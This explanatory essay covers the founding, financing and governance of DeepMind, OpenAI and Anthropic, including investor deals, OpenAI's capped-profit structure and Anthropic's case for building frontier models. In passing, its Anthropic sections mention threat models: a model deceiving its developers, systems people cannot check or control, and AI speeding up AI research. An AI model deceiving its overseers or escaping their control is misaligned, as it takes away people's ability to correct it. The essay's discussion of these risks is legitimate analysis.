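The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had to look for investors, unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists. Both laboratories set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person, and their founders thought it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014. OpenAI's founders started their laboratory in 2015 because they did not want Google to build AGI first. In 2019, OpenAI made a deal with Microsoft that resembled DeepMind's deal with Google in several ways.

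### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview for the website LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis hoped to manage the risk by gathering the best developers into a single team, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. Such a team would presumably have had no close rival to race, but it would have needed enough money to hire most of the best developers and enough computing power to keep them.

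DeepMind began by raising £2 million, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), reported that Hassabis did not have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. He seems to have sold to get computing power. According to *Book review*, Google could credibly promise enough, while Elon Musk, who feared corporate control of AI, might not have been able to raise the money for an independent DeepMind without Thiel's help.

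Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating conditions for the sale. A person familiar with it told Hodson that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said all three founders sat on the board, but as of 2019 neither company had named the board's members. Hassabis also obtained a pledge that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025).

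If Hodson's source was right, the Ethics Board had a great deal of power over AGI, which was still distant, but much less over anything that came before it. Nobody could say in 2014 which system would count as AGI. Google would want to sell less capable systems in the meantime, and the agreement, as Hodson described it, did not prevent those sales. Outsiders could not check whether the board met or what it decided.

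Hassabis had some power over Google. Many of his researchers felt more loyalty to him than to Google, which would rather employ them through DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But his laboratory was expensive. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, even after billing £54 million to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. If DeepMind had become independent with the same costs and lost that income, its founders would have had to find about £336 million a year and replace Google's computers.

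DeepMind had already lost some of its separation from Google by then. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to review DeepMind's health work, which used sensitive data from British hospitals. In November 2018 Google created its own health division. DeepMind announced within days that the team behind its main hospital app would move there, and the panel closed.

DeepMind's leaders tried for years to get a stronger legal position. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control AI this powerful, and that Google had ended the talks. Google could refuse because it owned all the shares and paid for the computers. The founders' best threat was to leave with their staff, but they would have had to start again without the company or Google's computers.

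By 2023, little of DeepMind could still be separated from Google. In April, Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported that Google was combining DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to speed up its progress. Hassabis ran the combined unit, which gave him influence over what Google built, perhaps more than an ethics board would have, but his job now included keeping Google competitive. The sale to Google did give him the resources he had wanted. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that DeepMind's parent had so much cash that it was borrowing less, as a share of its AI spending, than other large cloud companies.

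### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then published AI principles promising not to work on weapons or some kinds of surveillance, though they allowed other work for armed forces. It removed that promise in February 2025. "Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), adding that the benefits would have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm. In a blog post with another executive, he argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security.

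TIME found that Google was by then selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. In 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the U.S. Department of War use its models for what *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes as "essentially whatever the government wants", including autonomous weapons. The post calls the sale a cautionary tale.

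Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind, since governments were much more interested in AI in 2025 than in 2014. But the revision opened a market to Google, and the people who had received Google's 2014 promise now worked for Google. They could object or resign, as Turner did, but they had little chance of making it keep the promise. The assumption that a laboratory could sell itself and still hold its owner to the terms had clearly failed.

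### A laboratory to rival Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like startup employees if the project worked. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many others that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

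Opposing parties in a lawsuit released these emails, and each had reason to pick the ones that helped it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of quoting selectively from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another founder. The messages from 2015 and 2016 are still good evidence of what the founders believed, because they wrote them before they fell out.

OpenAI's founders worried mainly about who would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders' remedy was to spread AI widely. Brockman told a magazine's fact checker that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders also planned for accidents and misuse. Altman proposed bylaws requiring board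 approval to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Openness was less central to OpenAI's plan than its name suggested. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI got closer. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing helped with recruiting for now. Musk answered "Yup". Within a month of the launch, the founders had privately planned to publish less, while the public had heard a simpler version. When OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable systems, critics saw a broken promise.

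OpenAI's founders expected donors to fund it. Brockman's draft announcement mentioned $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

Musk and Altman were careful about dependence when they negotiated OpenAI's first contract with a large supplier, at a time when they had little at stake. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other researchers. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous. He wanted no contract, so that either side could end the arrangement at any time. Within a few days Microsoft had dropped the promotional duties and accepted an agreement that either side could end whenever it liked.

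### The cost estimate changes

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that these came from top people. He thought large computing clusters were worth having, but said they "play a less important role." If he was right, a nonprofit with good researchers could compete with a much richer company.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors to run one experiment about 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in a similar time. Google's large clusters, which had once given it only the modest advantage of running more experiments than a university, now let it run experiments that a university could not run at all. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger, and that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In OpenAI's own work on the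 video game Dota 2, each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified one-against-one version.

A month later he said OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running it over the next year would cost $5–6 million. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI.

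Donors could have paid for the first year. But if equipment spending had started at $12 million and tripled annually, it would have reached $324 million in the fourth year, and the cumulative total would have passed $10 billion in the seventh. Sutskever gave no growth rate, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a plan that looked affordable in 2017 could not rely on donations for long.

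The founders had written this assumption down beforehand, and it did fail. Much of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. Sutskever cited Google's use of 100 times the normal computing power to design one image classifier, and a Facebook paper on training with 256 processors at once. OpenAI chose a research program that needed enormous computing power, and a group studying safety without trying to lead would have needed far less. But the founders' theory of change required OpenAI to be ahead of Google, or at least level with it.

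### Who would control the new company

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed in July 2017 that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure for OpenAI. Brockman proposed that it remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company for research and hardware, and finally a government project at an unspecified date. The three also considered merging with Cerebras, a startup that was designing AI chips.

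Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50 to 60% of the shares, according to messages that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members and his influence fell to about a quarter. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told him they did not trust that his control would be temporary. They wrote that he had said he did not want to control AGI, but had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same message they told Altman that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

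They also blamed themselves for not pressing the question of control earlier, and wrote that they had let the idea of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Nobody had invested anything yet, but the prospect of shares had made two people who cared about the mission stop asking who would control AGI, and they noticed this only when they were about to sign.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The founders then spent months looking for other ways to raise money. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, recorded that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. She added that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky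 of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to it.

In January 2018 Altman was considering a public sale of digital tokens, in effect selling computing power in advance. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk thought the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk's car company, Tesla, argued that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. He wrote that DeepMind might be spending half a billion dollars a year, but that this was cheap for Alphabet, which had earned about $20 billion in 2016. He thought OpenAI could become a for-profit company and attract investment, but warned that building a product would take attention from research and that "investors might exert too much pressure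 in the wrong directions."

Musk forwarded this, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right. OpenAI recalled that it would have had a budget of $1 billion immediately, but that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could raise enough money. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle.

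The founders refused Musk's terms to prevent one person from controlling AGI, and so gave up their most important donor. They also turned down a billion dollars by refusing Tesla. If they had revised their strategy only for money, they would have accepted both offers. But their motives were mixed, because refusing also let them keep their own power.

### The Charter's promise

In January 2018, Brockman argued that OpenAI's biggest asset was "the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, do serious safety work, and refuse to join a last-minute race that might destroy the world, because it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died.

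The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

If OpenAI made Google hurry, it might increase the danger it had been founded to reduce. A credible promise to stand down would limit the damage, but OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to success. In 2018 DeepMind was the leading rival and so the most likely to benefit from the promise. It was also the rival OpenAI's founders were least likely to accept, because they had just told one another that its chief might become a dictator.

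OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, and it has not stopped competing with anyone. Anthropic, a rival with a strong claim to be safety-conscious, has competed with OpenAI since Anthropic was founded. OpenAI has not broken the letter of the promise, since it can always say that nobody has met the condition yet. But the promise became harder to keep each time OpenAI sold shares, because keeping it would now mean asking investors and employees to give up the returns they were hoping for.

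### How the capped-profit company worked

By March 2018 Altman was working on an investment by four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. Zilis noted that the corporations seemed willing to invest just for access. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Employees moved into the new entities and received equity.

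*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the protections. The partnership agreement put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profit, and OpenAI told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors would have no share in licenses for AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit and the rest of humanity.

The cap did little to restrain ordinary commercial pressure. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of the profits. Her returns stop at $1 billion, which she reaches only after OpenAI has distributed $100 billion. Until then she wants higher profits as much as any other shareholder does. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a critic who thought the cap was so high that it might as well not exist. That is fair if the cap was meant to restrain ordinary commercial pressure,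 but the founders had in mind a situation where AGI produced more wealth than any company had ever earned. In that situation, the cap would have mattered a great deal.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Later agreements gave Microsoft rights to as much as 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, according to Feldman and colleagues.

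The donations look small compared with these investments. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) is the main source for the later sums.

| Money | Sum | What the provider received |
|---|---|---|
| Donations promised in 2015 | $1 billion | No financial return |
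| Donations received | About $130 million | No financial return |
| Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | $1 billion | Capped returns, an exclusive cloud contract and commercial rights |
| Investment round, late 2024 | $6.6 billion | A stake that would become debt unless OpenAI restructured |
| Microsoft's total by the 2025 restructuring | $13.8 billion | 27% of the company |

Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times everything donors had given, and its total was larger than Sutskever's 2017 estimate for all the hardware AGI would need. OpenAI's tax filings still described the organization as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through the filing for 2023, four years after it had begun selling capped returns. This is a clear case of decoupling, whether it was intentional or someone just copied the sentence from year to year.

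### What OpenAI depended on

OpenAI's scarcest resource was computing power at a scale that few organizations could supply. It needed money mainly to buy computing power and hire researchers who knew how to use it. Computing power was a critical resource in Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, because by 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI could not carry out its projects even in theory without more of it.

A handful of large technology companies, including Google, controlled the supply of computing power. OpenAI had been founded to keep Google from getting AGI first, but it was renting computers from Google. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal "to move our computing from Google to Microsoft".

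Each alternative had a serious problem. Donations were too small, and the largest donor wanted control. Selling tokens might have ruined OpenAI's reputation. Tesla's directors owed their duty to Tesla's shareholders, as Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out. Cerebras was still developing its chips, and OpenAI lacked the capital to build data centers. Brockman's government project never got a date. The four or five corporations that wanted to invest in early 2018 look like the best option, because several suppliers would each have had less power over OpenAI than a single one.

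OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other, as DeepMind and Google did. Microsoft wanted a leading laboratory that would use its cloud and give it something to sell. But in 2019 Microsoft could have bought or built AI research elsewhere more easily than OpenAI could have found another billion dollars and another cloud provider. Three years earlier, Musk had insisted that OpenAI be free to leave Microsoft at any time. Microsoft was now OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, largest investor and preferred sales partner.

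Google's deal with DeepMind and Microsoft's deal with OpenAI were similar. In each, the laboratory kept special rights over AGI, and the larger company got most of what came before it. This made sense if AGI would arrive suddenly and earlier systems would matter little. It protected the founders much less if earlier systems became very valuable, because the larger company would by then have years of revenue at stake and a reason to argue that AGI had not arrived.

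### Whether capital required giving up control

Altman defended the change in a 2022 exchange of messages with Musk. He said OpenAI needed so much capital that he saw no alternative that would still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". He pointed out that the capped-profit structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Musk's own emails support the claim about capital, since he had told OpenAI to raise billions every year.

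Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports Musk's later complaint that OpenAI had become beholden to Microsoft. His own record weakens the complaint, because he had wanted to run the for-profit company himself and has since founded a competitor, xAI. He had also promised to cover whatever was missing from the $1 billion. Donors fell about $870 million short of that sum, a gap nearly as large as Microsoft's 2019 investment. The donations ran out partly because Musk stopped giving, so they are an imperfect measure of what donors could afford. But even the full billion would have lasted less than a year at the rate of spending he thought necessary.

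Other critics accept that OpenAI needed capital but deny that it had to give up control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points to foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe than in the United States. Studies have found them fairly profitable, and they seem to keep to their missions best when the foundation's directors are somewhat independent of the company's managers. A nonprofit can therefore keep control of a successful business it owns. But few such companies have had to raise billions of dollars before earning a profit, when investors can demand the most.

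In 2019 OpenAI's founders kept formal control, since the nonprofit's board could overrule the investors. But doing so would be hard, because OpenAI had one cloud provider and its employees held equity whose value depended on commercial success. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI chose both arrangements. Altman had written in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, so he had time to look for a second supplier or refuse exclusivity, though he might have found that nobody else would pay on those terms. Hassabis had bargained from a stronger position in 2013, with cash in the bank and another plan for raising money, but most of the concessions he won did not last.

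*Book review* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though it was hard. OpenAI was only partly independent. Its investors could not remove its directors in 2019, but by late 2024 they could make $6.6 billion conditional on a new corporate structure. The nonprofit's stake fell to 26% in the restructuring that followed.

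## 2020 to 2023: Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI and build a competitor

By the end of 2020, some of OpenAI's senior staff distrusted the laboratory, which its founders had started because they distrusted Google. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that learn to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. He left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

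### Why they left

Several former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had fallen out personally. A Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026 uses interviews with people at both companies to describe those quarrels in detail.

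The first disagreement came in 2016, before Dario Amodei had joined OpenAI. Brockman argued that AI's developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela Amodei and sat on OpenAI's board, thought they should tell the government first. The disagreement seems to have been about whom to warn, though The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* treats it as the start of a conflict between caution and growth.

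In 2017 Amodei hired an ethics adviser, who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting.

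Other disputes had little to do with safety. After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language model project, and Daniela offered to stop leading it rather than let him join. Dario was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of organizing complaints to the board. He named an executive as his source, but when the siblings called her in, she knew nothing about it.

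When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. These conditions fit both explanations for his departure. Neither concerns safety tests or the release of models, but anyone who thought the chief executive could not handle AGI responsibly would also want to report to someone else. Each company also has a reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Anthropic's staff describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which is more convincing if the founders left on principle.

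A memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence, because he wrote it before he had a brand to protect. He distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from public-good companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. This suggests that he really disagreed with OpenAI about its purpose. It also means that selling products was part of the plan before Anthropic existed.

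The company's legal purpose also included building AI from the start, so Anthropic did not begin as a pure research group that later decided to build the technology. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 incorporation document, which commits Anthropic to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced the last phrase with a reference to humanity's long-term benefit.

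### A threat model that included their old employer

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two dangers. The first is technical. People may be unable to check a system much more capable than they are, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system's goals conflict with theirs, the result could be dire. The second danger is that rapid progress will disrupt economies and the balance of power, and set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. The two dangers compound each other because people in a hurry build less carefully.

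OpenAI's founders had mostly worried that one person or company would control AGI, so they started a second laboratory. Anthropic's founders worried more that companies, now including OpenAI, might build it carelessly and too fast, so they started a third. Both groups added a competitor for reasons that made sense to them.

The founders had also helped create the conditions they feared. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when developers give it more data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and other laboratories noticed.

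### The argument for building frontier models

Most safety researchers could not afford to train a large model in 2021, and some thought nobody should train one. Anthropic gave four reasons for doing so.

- The most serious problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one of them, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles, which a weak model cannot do well.
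- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because they want to protect people from future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need convincing evidence of it, and that evidence probably has to come from large models.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to large models, but weaker reasons for starting another company to build them, since researchers could in principle study a model someone else had trained. Anthropic answered that, as well as doing research, a laboratory has to know how to put new safety methods into working systems quickly, and that people learn this by building the systems.

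A second argument is that commercial success gives Anthropic influence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and so makes its rivals compete on safety. A contributor to *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, an online discussion of a 2024 model, argued that other companies and legislators will adopt Anthropic's safety practices only if it matters in the industry, which requires products that people want.

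The research argument implies a differentiated hybrid, whose model could often be slightly behind the best, while the influence argument implies an integrated one. Anthropic used both, so it could defend almost any level of commercial ambition with one or the other.

Both rest on the belief that someone will build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The online commenter kouteiheika quoted this passage in order to attack it.

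### The bet as a calculation

Let r_n be the risk of catastrophe if a careless developer leads the field, and r_c the risk if a careful one leads. Let q be the chance that joining the race puts the careful developer in front, and a the risk that joining adds by making everyone compete faster. If the careful group stays out, the risk is r_n. If it joins, the risk is

q·r_c + (1 − q)·r_n + a

so joining lowers the risk only if

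a < q(r_n − r_c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r_n is 20%, r_c is 10% and q is 0.3. Without the extra competition, joining reduces the risk from 20% to 17%, so joining is worthwhile only if a is below 3 percentage points. If faster competition adds 2 points, the total risk is 19%, which is still lower than 20%.

If commercial pressure makes the careful developer less careful and r_c rises to 16%, the limit on a falls to 1.2 points. The same 2 points of risk from extra competition now bring the total to 20.8%, which is worse than if the company had never existed. The company would still be safer than its rival, at 16% against 20%, and could truthfully advertise this. So a company can be safer than its competitors without having reduced the danger.

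If rivals copy the careful company's methods, r_n falls when one of them leads. But if the careful people all leave the same employer, that employer may become more dangerous.

| Assumption | Most that faster competition can add before joining does harm |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.0 points |
| Commercial pressure raises r_c to 16% | 1.2 points |
| Rivals copy safety methods, so a careless leader's risk is 18% | 4.4 points |
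| Both of these changes | 2.6 points |
| The founders' departure makes a careless leader's risk 21% | 2.3 points |

With r_c at 16% and 2 points of extra competition, joining does a little good if rivals copy the company and does harm if none do. The race to the top is therefore nearly essential if a company under heavy commercial pressure is to do good by joining.

The variables also depend on one another. Competing harder makes a company more likely to lead, which raises q, but it also hurries everyone else, which raises a. If the company deliberately stays second, it keeps a low but gives up most of q, and has to rely on its research and on rivals' willingness to copy it.

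### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic*, a note on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the statement does not discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that the founders, funders, employees and company would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and that if Anthropic expected to resist, it needed to explain how. This objection concerns *r_c*. He also found nothing about how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention to its safety work, so the statement leaves out *a* and the copying effect.

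Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in March 2023. It wrote that it had to strike a balance, making every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology without being so cautious that careful researchers were left studying outdated systems. It also promised rules that outsiders could check, and published the first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was another attempt to address the worry about incentives. The founders' main complaint about OpenAI was that they could not trust its leaders, but in March readers could not yet verify most of what Anthropic said about itself.

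Another objection is that the founders should have stayed at OpenAI. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, from 2024, argues that each new company takes longer to catch up than the last, and that making ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than making a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. It suggests that worried researchers might do best to join Google. Amodei could reply that he had tried to change OpenAI from inside for more than four years, and that his influence there depended on promises he thought Altman had not kept. Anthropic's models also found plenty of users, so its founders avoided the outcome the article warned of. The stronger part of the objection concerns what OpenAI became without them, but nobody can observe what it would have become if they had stayed.

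The calculation also compares joining with doing nothing, but the founders had other options, such as advising governments or studying other companies' models. If that work would have cut the risk by 1 point, the limit in the original example falls from 3 points to 2.

The hardest case for the argument is the pessimistic one of three scenarios that Anthropic itself described. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough to make AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Careful developers reduce the risk substantially only in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic scenario, both risks are low. In the pessimistic one, both are high and almost equal, the limit on a is close to zero, and an extra competitor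 mostly makes the disaster happen sooner.

Anthropic answered that in a pessimistic scenario its role would be to collect evidence that safety methods had failed and "sound the alarm", so that the world could stop. It added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable plan, and a warning from a company that gives up its own income would be very persuasive. But Anthropic would have to conclude that nobody should build its main product, and its investors, its employees and Matuschak's incentives would all push against that conclusion. The statement also says that the company had "little attachment" to its research plans and expected to change them as it learned more. This flexibility is healthy in research, but it makes later changes harder to judge.

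Some critics worry about a different danger. One of them, kouteiheika, pointed to Anthropic's work with the Pentagon and the data company Palantir, and thought the real danger was that rich and powerful people would keep AI for themselves. Someone with that worry would see a careful company that leads the field and shares little of its research as part of the problem.

### What Anthropic said about speeding up AI

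Anthropic's written position in March 2023 was fairly modest. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. Its one example was that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

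According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Some employees feared that releasing Claude would lead other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing later ones. Amodei agreed enough to hold it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, starting the race before Anthropic had released Claude. Two years later, Amodei said of his decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do".

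Holding back Claude is the best early evidence that the founders meant what they said, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how much that chance was worth, so giving it up felt like a smaller sacrifice than it looks now. The decision also postponed the race by only a few months, because Anthropic could not control OpenAI's releases. Partners including Notion and DuckDuckGo tested Claude for some months before Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

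Some people heard a stronger promise in private. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It says the writer known as Gwern had a similar impression. The post describes this as Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, but not a hard public commitment. In another online discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a participant summarized the claim that senior staff had privately told safety researchers much the same thing, and noted that nobody had quotes.

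Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, remembers it differently. He wrote in 2024 that before he joined, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, not as a rule against advancing the state of the art. Most likely, Amodei described an intention and some listeners took it as a promise. If so, he did not break a formal commitment, but the misunderstanding still mattered, because one of those listeners was deciding whether to invest and Anthropic did not publicly correct the impression in time.

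In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its competitors on most of the common tests. A defender of the company in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* replied that this was advertising, and that being slightly better on selected measures a year after OpenAI's GPT-4 would hardly speed up the AI race. Another participant answered that perceptions matter too, because a rival that believes it has fallen behind will hurry even if it hasn't.

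The release was consistent with what Anthropic had written in 2023, because the model's lead over GPT-4 was small and Anthropic had never promised to stay behind. Whether the release broke the reported promise depends on the word "meaningfully", which nobody had defined. Interconnects noted that by the autumn of 2024 many people thought Anthropic had the strongest public model, though at its founding Anthropic had repeatedly said it did not want to contribute to an arms race.

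In 2023 Anthropic warned that AI systems which help with AI research could make the transition to powerful AI "especially swift", and hence harder to manage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is now Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic can say that its rivals are doing the same. That may be true, but a company that reasons this way no longer thinks its own restraint has much effect.

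### Who paid for it

Anthropic's first investors were mostly people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety research for years, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has since written that the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, and that he thought they did not want the profit motive to heavily influence their early strategy. If he is right, the founders understood the danger of depending on investors and chose theirs to reduce it.

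In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million. About $500 million came from FTX and its associates, who received non-voting shares. Singh notes that FTX collapsed only 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The collapse ruined several nonprofits' plans, but Anthropic already had its money. FTX's bankruptcy estate held about 8% of the company and in 2024 sold shares to institutional investors for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The stake had passed from an investor who cared about AI risk to creditors who wanted the highest price, and Anthropic had no say in the change.

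Anthropic soon needed more money than its safety-minded investors could provide. In April 2023, a month after the statement on safety, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was pitching investors on a model ten times more capable than the best then available, which would cost $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also told these investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay just behind the frontier, though a company could in theory build the best model and not release it.

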